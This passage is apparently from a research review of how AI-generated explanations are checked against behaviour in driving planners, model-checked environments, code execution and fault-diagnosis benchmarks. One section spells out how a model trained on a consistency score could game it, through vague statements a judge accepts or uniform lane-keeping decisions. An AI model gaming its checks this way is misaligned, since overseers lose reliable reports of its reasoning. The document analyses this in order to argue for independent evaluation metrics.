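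Training with ADE-Reason made the planner less consistent, possibly partly because of the reward formula. A difference of only 0.3 between the logarithms gives a reward of 0.995, and differences could easily be larger because the logarithms are sums over 24 waypoints. If every output in a group gets a reward of almost 1, GRPO has little basis for ranking one above another. The poor result may reflect this setting of the formula rather than the general idea.

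Training with ADE-Swap produced almost the same consistency as training with trajectory error alone. But ADE-Swap is meant to make the trajectory depend on the text, which Gemini's checks don't measure. Foutter and colleagues didn't edit the trained planners' text to see whether their trajectories changed.

Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists to images of 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio responded consistently in both text and trajectory in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes versus three. The planner's trajectory was appropriate in 21 scenes, but its text correctly identified the hazard in only 12. So even after training for consistency, the planner reacted appropriately in at least nine scenes without correctly identifying the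 hazard.

### Raising the score without improving the reasoning

Suppose a model's stated plan is to change lanes in 20 of 100 scenes, and its trajectory matches that plan in 10 of them. In the other 80, the stated plan is to keep its lane, and the trajectory matches in 76. Its consistency score is 86%.

The model could replace each announced lane change with "adjust for the traffic ahead". Foutter and colleagues instructed Gemini, when checking a justification against the waypoints, to pass it if it is vague and makes no specific claim about motion. A judge following this rule would accept all 20 statements, so the score would rise to 96% without any change in the driving.

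NVIDIA's rule gives no reward for text without a recognisable decision, which offers some protection. But the model could announce and plan lane keeping in all 100 scenes. If its stated decision and plan still matched 95% of the time, it would score 95%, and the car would wait behind every stopped lorry. A reward for following the human driver's path would discourage this, so the result would depend on how the developer weighted the rewards.

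Foutter and colleagues don't report whether their planner's text became vaguer or its manoeuvres less varied. Vagueness can't explain the whole improvement, because the waypoints also matched the decision more often, and the planner had to choose that decision from a fixed list. A shift towards easier decisions could have contributed.

### Why training and testing need separate metrics

After a developer trains a model on a consistency score, a higher score may mean that the model's reasoning and actions agree more often, or that the model has learned to produce output the scorer accepts. Distinguishing between the two requires a metric that the developer did not use to train the model or to choose which trained version to keep.

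The results from Foutter and colleagues lack this separation because Gemini wrote the reference reasoning, labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the finished planners. If Gemini tends to miss a kind of mismatch, Pinocchio will probably learn to miss it too, training won't discourage the planner from producing it, and the final score won't reflect it. Gemini's agreement with human annotators doesn't remove this concern, because the annotators worked on examples from before the planner had learned to score well with the critic.

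Rewarding a model for passing a check can also make that check less useful for finding the remaining mismatches. This may partly explain why the label-matching monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* missed most of Alpamayo 1.5's mismatches. If NVIDIA used a similar check as a reward, training might already have removed many of the mismatches the monitor could detect.

A separate test could have human annotators check a sample of the trained model's outputs, or use a monitor with different evidence, such as lane positions. It should also measure how many statements contain a checkable claim and how often the model announces each manoeuvre, because those two figures would reveal both ways of raising the score in the example above.

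### Can training create real dependence?

Training for agreement can produce more than a superficial match. In the earlier example of the parked van, the images are the same whether the model writes "stop" or "pass", so the planner can't use them to work out which sentence to match. Using the text is one way to earn the reward reliably, but the model could also learn to write the same sentence every time, which the planner could match without reading it.

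Zhang and colleagues built this idea into Commit2Drive, using consistency losses as well as reinforcement learning. They treat the stated decision and its target value as a commitment, which a component called the Maneuver Bank converts into a code for the planner.

A planner could ignore this code if each scene had only one correct trajectory, since it could learn that trajectory from the images. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the human-like expert's path in each scene and changed the timing to create a trajectory for every other safe and legal decision. The images are the same across these examples, so the planner needs the commitment to select the right trajectory.

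They then forced the model to make different decisions. The trajectory followed the forced decision in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. The trajectories for the four decisions were 8.38 metres apart on average. Because the researchers changed the decision themselves, this is much stronger evidence than agreement alone that the trajectory causally depends on the decision.

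Removing the alternative trajectories had the largest effect, raising the mismatch between decision and plan from 2% to 25%. Removing the consistency losses raised it only to 8%. The training losses include the same rule that classifies trajectories, so the low mismatch isn't an independent result. The distance between the trajectories is better evidence that the decisions lead to different driving.

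Commit2Drive's planner may still not follow the stated decision, because the constraint is, as Zhang and colleagues put it, "learned and not guaranteed", and nothing enforces it while the car is driving. The decision itself can also be wrong. The model rules out unsafe decisions using its own perception, so if it misses a pedestrian, it may commit to accelerating and then accelerate. The planner also receives only the decision and its target, so the experiment can't show that the reasons in the text had any influence.

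The evidence from Alpamayo is less direct. Reinforcement learning may be why Alpamayo 1.5 responds more consistently to edited text than Alpamayo-R1, but the two versions also use different underlying language models. Foutter and colleagues' planners would allow a cleaner comparison because they share a starting point and differ only in their rewards. If editing the decision changed the trajectory more in the planner trained with Pinocchio than in the one trained on trajectory error alone, the consistency reward would have made the trajectory depend more on the decision.

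## How accurately do language models explain another system's behaviour?

When a language model explains a machine that other software controls, an evaluator can check the model's claims against the machine. This requires a description of the machine's task precise enough to show whether each claim is true.

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested three language models in this way. Their oracle was a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the correct answers from a formal description of the task.

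### How the oracle works

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a task in which an agent makes a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. It can be a short program or a large neural network.

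A probabilistic model checker takes an MDP and a question in formal logic, such as "what is the highest possible probability of eventually reaching the exit?" The answer is exact, whereas a simulation would only give an estimate from a sample of runs. Gross and Spieker use three quantities:

- V(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s.
- Q(s, a) is the highest probability of reaching the goal if the agent first takes action a and then acts optimally.
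- D(s), the danger value, is the lowest probability of ever entering an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from s.

The first two are linked. The value of an action is the average value of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions.

Suppose a robot on a slippery floor has to reach an exit and avoid a trap. Moving right takes it to a square with a value of 0.9 with probability 0.8, and otherwise it slides into the trap, which has a value of 0. So

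Q(s, right) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72.

Moving down always takes the robot to a corridor with a value of 0.7, so Q(s, down) is 0.70. If the robot fails to reach the exit from there, it ends up in a harmless storeroom that it can't leave. Moving up leads to a square with a value of 0.6 half the time and to the trap the other half, so Q(s, up) is 0.30. The best action is to move right, which gives a V(s) of 0.72. D(s) is 0 because the robot can avoid the trap completely by moving down.

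### Grading a sample explanation

The robot moves right, and a language model produces this explanation: "Moving right gave the robot its best chance of reaching the exit, about 70%, and was also the safest choice."

The claim about the best chance is correct, since 0.72 is the highest of the three values. The claim about safety is false, because moving right leads to the trap at least 20% of the time and moving down never does.

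The probability is harder to grade. According to the paper, an answer is correct only if it equals V(s), so 70% would be wrong. This rule is harsh, because an engineer would accept 70% as a fair summary. A tolerance of a few percentage points would be more useful, provided the evaluator sets it before seeing the answers.

An explanation can also combine correct figures into a false claim. "The robot had a 72% chance of reaching the exit and could avoid the trap" is misleading even though V(s) is 0.72 and D(s) is 0. The robot has to move right to get the 72% chance and down to avoid all danger, so no policy achieves both. Gross and Spieker's questions cover success and danger separately, so they wouldn't reveal this mistake.

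### The questions

Gross and Spieker reason that any explanation of a decision is made up of smaller claims about the environment. They test these claims with ten types of question:

- For one state: how likely is success from here, and is this state a bottleneck?
- For the actions in a state: which is best, which is worst, and how do they all rank?
- For a group of states: does it contain a dead end, and does it contain a bottleneck?
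- For two states: which is more promising, which is safer, and which is the bottleneck?

A dead end is a state, such as the storeroom, from which the agent can no longer succeed. A bottleneck is a state that every successful run passes through. To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the software changes the MDP so that the agent can never leave that state, and checks whether the chance of success from the start falls to zero.

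An environment can have thousands of states, and many of them make easy questions. Gross and Spieker therefore give each possible question a difficulty score, δ, and select the highest-scoring ones. For the best action,

δ = 1 − (number of best actions) / (number of available actions),

which is 0.67 for the robot, as only one of its three actions is best. For a full ranking, δ is 1 minus the smallest gap between neighbouring values. The robot's two best actions differ by only 0.02, so δ is 0.98. Two states are hard to compare if their values or dangers are close, and a question about success is hard if the correct probability is near one half. For bottlenecks, the score is based on how many of the shortest routes between other states run through a state, since a busy state can look like a bottleneck without being one.

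The seven environments were Frozen Lake (a slippery grid), the river-crossing puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, a water-jug puzzle, a delivery task, stock trading, job scheduling and dam control. The three open-weight models were the very small Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step before it answers. Each prompt described the environment and one or more states, and each model answered it once. Gross and Spieker aimed for 20 questions of each type per environment, and also scored randomly chosen answers.

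### The scores

| | Questions selected for difficulty | Questions selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% | 55% |
| Random answers | 51% | 54% |

Scores differ widely between question types. These averages, calculated from the published scores, are for the questions selected for difficulty. The three question types about bottlenecks apply to only two environments.

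| Question | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 81% | 74% | 68% | 54% |
| Best action | 79% | 76% | 51% | 33% |
| Worst action | 88% | 69% | 38% | 37% |
| Full ranking | 95% | 78% | 46% | 64% |
| Dead end in a group | 76% | 66% | 50% | 46% |
| More promising state | 88% | 86% | 35% | 52% |
| Safer state | 81% | 35% | 21% | 73% |
| Is this a bottleneck? | 100% | 89% | 22% | 54% |
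| Bottleneck in a group | 93% | 63% | 48% | 43% |
| Which is the bottleneck? | 100% | 94% | 51% | 49% |

Gross and Spieker rank dead ends as the hardest type, with an average accuracy of 59%, followed by worst actions at 60%. Their averages include the random answers, so they partly reflect how easy each type is to guess. Dead ends were also hardest for Qwen3.5, but it was better at finding the worst action than the best.

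An engineer would particularly want to know when a machine has reached a dead end, meaning it can no longer complete its task. Gemma 3 1B scored exactly 50% on dead ends in all seven environments. Half of the groups contained a dead end, so it would get this score by giving the same answer every time. Qwen3.5, the strongest model, also scored exactly 50% in job scheduling and dam control.

Some of the scores must include partial credit, although Gross and Spieker describe them as the share of tests passed. Random answers scored 54% on the chance of success, even though a random number would almost never equal V(s). The score may be 1 minus the size of the error. If the correct probability is near one half, random numbers between 0 and 1 would then score 75% on average, which is almost exactly what random answers scored on the difficult questions about job scheduling and the dam. Under that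 rule, a model could get nearly full marks on the supposedly hardest questions by always answering "50%".

### Did the smallest model do worse than guessing?

Gross and Spieker conclude that Gemma 3 1B did worse than chance on the difficult questions because it committed to wrong answers. This conclusion depends on very few questions.

In four of the environments, random answers scored exactly 0% or 100% on "more promising state" and "safer state". This would be extremely unlikely with 20 questions, so each score probably comes from only one or two questions. But each counts as much towards the environment's average as a score based on 20. Gemma 3 1B got one of these eight right, and the random answers got six right.

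Without those eight scores, Gemma 3 1B averages 50% and the random answers average 47%. The model was close to chance, but there is little evidence that it did worse than guessing. The two stronger models stay in the same order, with Qwen3.5 averaging 83% and Gemma 4 31B averaging 72%.

### Did the difficulty scores find harder questions?

Gross and Spieker compared the two ways of selecting questions in 220 cases, one for each combination of model, environment and question type. Selecting for difficulty lowered the score in 75 cases, raised it in 61 and left it unchanged in 84. They describe the effect as modest but statistically significant (p = 0.035).

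Selecting for difficulty did not consistently raise or lower the two stronger models' scores, which fell in 31 cases and rose in 31. The overall difference comes from Gemma 3 1B, whose scores fell in 17 cases and rose in 11, and from the random answers, whose scores fell in 27 and rose in 19.

Gross and Spieker attribute the changes in the random answers' scores to sampling noise, because guessing shouldn't depend on difficulty. But for questions about best actions, the chance of guessing correctly depends on difficulty by definition. If one of three actions is best, a guess fails with probability 2/3, and the difficulty δ is also 2/3. Selecting for difficulty reduced the random answers' score on best actions from 64% to 33%. Making guesses less likely to succeed is useful, but it doesn't show that the questions require better reasoning.

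Several of the other difficulty scores favour questions on which mistakes do little harm. If a model names "down" as the robot's best action, following that advice would cut the chance of success from 72% to 70%, whereas "up" would cut it to 30%. Both answers fail the test, but only the second would matter much to an engineer. Questions with nearly tied actions are good for finding the limits of a model's reasoning, but a test for practical use should also report V(s) − Q(s, a), the chance of success lost by taking the model's answer.

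### Familiar puzzles

Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river-crossing puzzle and 98% on the water jugs, but 74% on the dam and 59% on job scheduling, where random answers scored 53%. The two puzzles are classics whose solutions probably appeared many times in its training data, so Qwen3.5 may have memorized part of the answers. The puzzles also have no randomness, which could make them easier for a model that reasons step by step.

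Without the two puzzles, Qwen3.5's average is 79% and Gemma 4 31B's is 71%. Renaming the animals and changing which pairs are unsafe would help separate memory from reasoning, and the model checker could calculate the new answers immediately.

### Explaining a particular policy

All of these questions concern optimal behaviour in an environment. An engineer usually wants to know why a particular machine did what it did, and the machine may not have behaved optimally.

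If the robot had moved down, the oracle could show that moving right was slightly better, but not why the robot moved down. The robot's developers might have penalised the trap heavily during training, or the policy might have learned to follow walls. A language model could answer every question about the square correctly and still give the wrong reason for the robot's move.

Gross and Spieker consider passing necessary, but not sufficient, for faithful explanations of any policy. It is necessary for explanations that depend on success or danger, but the claim is too strong as a general rule. "The robot follows the left-hand wall" could fully explain a simple policy, and a model could work that out from the robot's movements without knowing which action was best.

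The same oracle could answer questions about a particular policy. Once the policy is fixed, chance alone determines what happens, so the model checker can calculate how likely that policy is to succeed or enter an unsafe state. Gross and Spieker point this out but didn't include such questions in their experiments.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, shows why we can't identify a policy's reasons from its optimal behaviour alone. He analysed a policy for treating sepsis in an MDP that other researchers had built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieved the best possible probability of survival. But when he removed inputs one at a time to see which changed its decisions, he found that it relied mainly on previous doses, not on the patient's changing condition. A language model might explain one of the policy's decisions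 by citing a fall in blood pressure. That explanation would be wrong if the reading had no influence on the policy, even if the blood pressure had fallen and the treatment was optimal.

### When the machine does something unexpected

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested explanations of policies they had written themselves, so they knew the reasons behind each action. The policies were simple programs that controlled a medic and an engineer in a simulated search for victims under rubble. Under a "rescue" policy, they clear rubble and help victims as soon as they find them, while under a "search" policy they explore every room first. In some situations, both policies lead to the same next step.

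GPT-4 explained that step under three conditions. In the first, it received only the situation and the action. In the second, it also received examples of the policy's behaviour. In the third, it received a decision path, which is the list of rules that led to the action in a decision tree trained to imitate the policy. An expert judged 20 explanations for each combination. The table gives the share that identified the correct strategy.

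| Actual policy | Situation only | With examples | With decision path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Search | 0% | 0% | 90% |

No model could know which policy was in control from the situation and the action alone. GPT-4 usually assumed that a robot in a rescue task was trying to rescue people, so its 70% reflects an assumption that happened to be right. The examples could have revealed the search policy, but GPT-4 didn't use them successfully. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones may do better with the examples.

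If a test includes only machines that behave as intended, a language model can score well by describing what they were meant to do. This is a serious problem for a verification tool, because a faulty machine often doesn't do what its task would lead people to expect. The test also needs machines that pursue a different goal or follow a fixed routine.

Even with the decision path, only 35% of GPT-4's explanations of the search policy in the same situations identified the specific goal, such as the room the robot was heading for. In a separate study, 29 participants couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts, so human review may not catch the remaining mistakes.

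For some robots, ordinary software can find the reason for a decision. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a program for robots controlled by behaviour trees, which are fixed arrangements of conditions and actions that a robot works through. The program searches for changes that would have led to a different decision. In one example, a robot ends a memory exercise because the user's frustration is 0.8, and would have repeated the sequence if it had been 0.7 or lower.

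The program was tested by changing one variable at the start of a simulation, finding the first point at which the robot behaved differently, and asking the program why. The changed variable was among the program's explanations in all 687 randomly generated cases in which behaviour changed, and in all 196 cases from the memory exercise. The program was also reported to be faster and more accurate than a language model.

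Their measure is close to recall, and it doesn't penalise extra explanations. The program averaged 9.7 explanations per question in the memory exercise and sometimes gave as many as 37. A program that listed every variable would also score 100%. Still, each explanation comes from a search through a causal model of the robot, so it is correct if that model is. A language model could then turn the result into readable text, which is a much smaller task than finding the cause.

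### Predicting what a program does

Researchers can grade claims about software more simply, by running it. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. The models received the code and an input but couldn't run anything. They had to predict the final output for a short run and a long run, and the values of selected variables at two points in the long run.

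One of the programs reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a running total after each character. The short input has 5 characters and the long one has 1,002. For the long input, the model also had to give the total and two other values after 501 characters and after the last character.

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values during the loop | Values after the loop |
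|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

With high reasoning, the gap between the best and worst of the four models is at most 11 percentage points on short runs but 49 points on values after the loop. An evaluator who tested only short runs would conclude that the models were about equally accurate.

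The results don't establish that length itself causes the errors, because a longer input can also lead to larger numbers and different branches of the code. Questions about variables often require several correct values, while the final output may be a single number, so part of that drop may come from the grading. Every model failed nearly all the questions about one library routine, with the best setting answering 6 of 120 correctly and the others none. Chen and colleagues caution that one routine doesn't represent library code in general.

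Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, tested how well language models could work out from source code which functions call one another when a program runs. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average F1 of 72.9%.

A verification tool doesn't have to depend on these predictions. If an explanation states a controller's speed limit at a junction, the tool can look up the value in the log or run the controller again. A language model needs to predict such values only when neither option is available. In that case, the test by Chen and colleagues suggests that the model's answers about the middle of a long run need particular caution.

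### Systems without a formal model

Gross and Spieker suggest that their scores indicate how far engineers can trust the same language models on systems that have no formal model, but their experiments don't test this. Each of their environments has a limited number of states and actions, and the prompt describes the task. Neither is true of a car on a public road. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) found that older language models were worse at interpreting agents with continuous actions, such as steering by any angle, which is a reason to doubt that the scores would be the same on systems without a formal model.

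To test the claim, researchers would have to collect explanations of a more realistic system whose behaviour they understood by other means. If the language models that did best in the seven environments also did best on that system, the scores would at least help in choosing between models. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) uses simulated failures with known causes because the true cause of a real robot's failure can't be observed.

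Another option is to look for contradictions in the language model's own answers. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that fix bugs and explain the fix. Its method, MetaReJ, makes altered copies of the faulty program. Some are written differently but have the same bug, and others have a different bug. The model explains how to fix each copy and then decides whether each explanation also applies to the original. It should accept the explanations for copies with the same bug and reject the rest. If it often does the opposite, MetaReJ flags the original explanation as wrong.

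In one case, a function returned a piece of text without checking that it existed. The model attributed the bug to returning the text at all, even though returning it was correct. The model's fix passed every available test but was still wrong, and contradictions in its later answers revealed the mistake.

On 1,756 hand-labelled explanations, MetaReJ had an average precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.64 in flagging wrong explanations. The precision is high partly because an estimated three-quarters of the explanations were wrong. Flagging every explanation would have given a precision of about 0.76 and a recall of 1. The estimate is derived from the precision, the recall and the Matthews correlation of 0.39, which takes into account both true and false positives and negatives. It is rough because the published figures are averages over several repair systems.

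MetaReJ also misses errors that a language model makes consistently. If a model always assumes that a robot in a rescue task is rescuing people, its answers about altered versions of the scene may all agree and all be wrong. Checking claims against the code avoids this weakness. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) does this with automated code analysis after the model has produced its reasoning, but still reports false alarms and missed errors.

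## How are verification tools tested on sensor data and faults?

Engineers rarely have a complete formal model of an underwater vehicle or a large online service, so they can't calculate the correct answers as Gross and Spieker did for their seven small environments. Researchers can instead test verification tools on failures with known causes. In fault injection, they break something on purpose, record the sensor data, and check whether the tool finds the fault. They can also use real failures that engineers have already diagnosed.

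Either way, the evaluator gets a label for the cause, but a tool can produce the right label for the wrong reason.

### A vote on every alarm

In *AIVV*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used injected faults to test a tool that reviews alarms from an unmanned underwater vehicle. They simulated the vehicle and monitored its yaw angle, the direction it points.

A neural network predicts each yaw reading from the ones before it. If y is the measured angle and ŷ the predicted one, the detector raises an alarm when

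|ŷ − y| > C.

Kwon and colleagues initially set C so that about 95% of normal readings stay within it. The other 5% raise false alarms, about two or three every second at 50 readings per second. A sharp turn can cause many more.

Three language-model agents then vote on whether each alarm is a real fault:

- The Requirements Engineer checks the reading against the vehicle's operating limits.
- The Failure Manager checks how far the vehicle has deviated and whether it is recovering.
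- The System Engineer considers the vehicle's dynamics and the detector's weaknesses.

Three agents vote on whether a flagged reading is a fault, and two votes confirm it. If the majority votes against a fault, two more agents retrain a copy of the detector or adjust its value of C. If the copy no longer flags the reading, it replaces the original. Otherwise, the three agents vote once more, and that result is final.

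The copy only has to accept a reading that the agents have just called harmless. If the agents have overlooked a real fault, the detector may learn to accept it, and similar faults may never reach the agents again.

### The fault validation rate

Kwon and colleagues tested the tool on three simulated missions: hovering, mapping an area in parallel lines, and a complex mission with irregular course changes. They ran each mission with 75 random seeds and 409 test readings per run. They injected an electrical sensor fault into the first two missions and a mechanical damper failure into the third, always at the same moment. The fault validation rate is the percentage of seeds in which the agents "successfully validated the failure scenario".

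| | Hovering | Mapping | Complex mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45.33% | 0% | 0% |
| With the agents' vote | 98.67% | 80% | 73.33% |
| With the vote and retraining | 100% | 89.33% | 93.33% |

The vote accounts for most of the improvement, and retraining adds another 20 percentage points on the complex mission. But Kwon and colleagues don't specify how many readings the tool can misjudge before a run counts as a failure. On the mapping mission, initial accuracy on individual readings was 99.4%, or two to three errors per run, but the detector alone scored 0%, which suggests that a few errors were enough to fail a run. On the complex mission, accuracy after retraining was 84.7%, or about 63 errors per run, but the validation rate was 93.33%.

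These figures are compatible if the 84.7% measures only the detector and the agents corrected nearly all of its errors. However, Kwon and colleagues call the figures "Council Loop Accuracy", and the council is the three voting agents. If the figures include the agents' votes, the standard for success must have differed between the missions.

The experiment also doesn't show that the second check needs a language model. Much of the agents' work is comparing numbers with limits. In one published example, the Failure Manager votes against a fault because the peak deviation, 16.81, is below the limit of 37.57. A few lines of ordinary code could make the same comparison, but Kwon and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

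The range of faults is also narrow. Kwon and colleagues give gradual sensor drift as a reason for keeping C small, but in their data, drift is part of the background noise and the faults to detect are sudden.

The agents are also slow. On the complex mission, their average response times add up to about 15 minutes per run if they work one after another, while the 409 readings cover only 8.2 seconds of motion. At that speed, the tool could review a recorded mission but not monitor the vehicle in real time.

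### Why three votes may not be much better than one

A majority vote reduces errors only if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose three agents are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.

Voting would therefore cut the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. But the agents in AIVV are not independent. The prompt for the System Engineer tells it to use the Failure Manager's findings as its primary signal. Suppose it copies the Failure Manager's verdict 80% of the time and otherwise judges for itself. Whenever it copies, those two votes decide the result, so the majority is wrong as often as the Failure Manager is. The overall error rate is

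0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10.4% ≈ 18.1%.

Each agent is still wrong 20% of the time, but the copying has removed four-fifths of the benefit of voting. Shared data can have the same effect. All three agents rely on the same telemetry and detector, so a misleading prediction could lead them all to the same mistake.

Kwon and colleagues also rotated the five language models among the five roles. The validation rate was 100% in the original arrangement and 93.33% when a smaller model from the same GPT-OSS family served as Failure Manager. In the three arrangements with a LLaMA or Qwen model in that role, it fell to between 44% and 56%. They attribute the difference to GPT-OSS's ability to reason about trajectories. It could also arise if the Failure Manager effectively controlled two votes, since two independent models could have outvoted a weak one in that role. But every rotation changed all five roles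 at once, and some of the failures came from badly formatted output.

The System Engineer doesn't always follow the Failure Manager, either. In a published summary of 24 readings, the Failure Manager voted for a fault 11 times, while the Requirements Engineer and the System Engineer each voted for one 23 times, so the System Engineer disagreed with the Failure Manager at least 12 times. To find out how much the vote helps, an evaluator would need to count how often two agents are wrong about the same reading.

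### The right verdict for the wrong reason

The fault validation rate doesn't depend on the agents' reasons. Suppose the yaw sensor fails and an agent votes for a fault, explaining that "a strong current is pushing the vehicle off course". The vote is correct, but an engineer who relied on the explanation would blame the current and leave the broken sensor in place.

The System Engineer's suggested repairs raise a similar concern. On the hovering mission, the injected fault was in a sensor, but the agent proposed new settings for the controller. One change raised the proportional gain from 0.5 to 0.7, which makes the vehicle react more strongly to an error in its measured heading. If the measurement is false, a stronger reaction could worsen the problem. Kwon and colleagues tried the settings in the simulator and describe the result as a proof of concept.

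*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that AI agents for scientific work can restore a system's behaviour without identifying what was wrong, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. The agents could interpret a single piece of evidence and revise a belief that it contradicted. But they had trouble predicting what would follow from each possible cause, which they needed to do to choose between the causes.

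An evaluator can catch some of these errors by grading the location and the mechanism of a fault separately. In one case from *CTBench* (2026), a test of fault-finding in telecom networks, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 identified the correct firewall and address but blamed a routing error. An engineer following this diagnosis would have changed the wrong setting, because the actual fault was that nobody had enabled the firewall's backup protocol.

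### Benchmarks for failures in software services

The largest tests of this kind use online services made up of many small programs that depend on one another. A fault in one program can slow down several others, so the most obvious symptom may appear in a program other than the faulty one. The evidence consists of logs, measurements such as memory use, and traces, which record how each request passed from program to program.

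Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three company systems, with 68 GB of such data. The model has to name one or more of the faulty component, the time of the failure and its cause. In January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, 11.34%. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%.

Knowledge of the system can matter as much as the choice of model. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) had GPT-5.2 diagnose failures from one part of OpenRCA. It solved 14.1% of them, and 35.9% when given rules that another agent had extracted from failures in a similar deployment. Rules written without access to those failures raised the score only to 19.2%. A tool that does well on one service may therefore need new rules for the next. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards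 Hide System-Specific Winners*, warn against choosing a tool by its combined score across several systems.

Scores also vary widely between benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* covers failures in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. GPT-5.6 Sol currently leads with 56.2%. The best score at launch in May 2026 was 47%, according to Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026). On Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both have perfect scores. Edge Delta sells monitoring software and designed the test, so its results need independent confirmation.

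The scoring rule explains part of ITBench-AA's difficulty. A model scores zero if it misses any cause. If it finds them all, its score is its precision, so naming the only true cause and one false one gives 50%.

Some models lose marks for naming the fault-injection software as an additional cause. They are right in a sense, because the software did start the failure, but it would not be present in an ordinary incident. A model that learned to look for it would do well on injected faults without getting better at diagnosing real ones.

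### Grading the path from cause to symptom

None of these scores shows whether the model understood how the fault spread. OpenRCA's labels contain only causes, so Gopal and Krishnan gave an agent the correct cause and had it reconstruct a chain of evidence from the data. They caution that a model that knows the answer can build a convincing chain even if the evidence alone wouldn't have been enough to identify that cause. A chain built this way is a poor reference for grading another model's reasoning.

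When researchers inject a fault, they know the cause and can trace its effects forward to the symptom. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to label 500 failures with a verified causal path. On average, 11 frontier models found the exact set of causes in only 20.7% of cases. They named at least one correct cause in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%. Roughly a fifth of the diagnoses that named a correct cause therefore lacked a verified explanation of how it led to the symptom.

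Some injected faults are unsuitable for testing because they have no visible consequences, and a model could lose marks for failing to explain them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), only 1,430 of 9,152 injections produced failures that passed validation, which included a check for a noticeable effect on users. The 11 diagnostic methods tested on these failures ranked the right cause first only 21% of the time.

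Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, drew 500 failures from this benchmark and added the paths by hand. They scored each model's account with two F1 measures, one for the affected services and one for the directed links between them. If E is the set of links in the model's account and E* the set of true links,

link F1 = 2 × |E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|).

Suppose a database fault disrupts the order service, which disrupts the checkout, which disrupts the website. The model names all four services and gets two of the three links right, but it replaces the link from the database to the order service with one from the database to the checkout. It gets full marks for the cause and the services, but its link F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67.

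That is also the highest average in the study, even when counting only runs with the correct cause. The table shows four of the ten combinations of language model and agent framework, the software the model uses to examine the data.

| Framework and model | Correct cause | Service F1, cause correct | Link F1, cause correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen3.5-plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
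| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen3.5-plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Replacing Qwen with Claude Sonnet raised accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points but hardly changed the quality of the path. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy scores would wrongly expect the explanations to have improved too.

The link score measures how accurate each agent's account of the path is. The agent wrote this account at the end of its investigation and could include links it had never examined, so even a high score wouldn't show that the agent had used the path to find the cause.

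Grading the records of a tool's investigation can help engineers improve the tool as well as judge it. In 68% of its failed runs with Qwen and 54% of those with Sonnet, ThinkDepth.ai claimed a link between two services without checking the requests that passed between them. Lu and colleagues built a prototype to catch this and other recurring mistakes, and it raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points on two other benchmarks.

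### Leaving the verdict to a formal monitor

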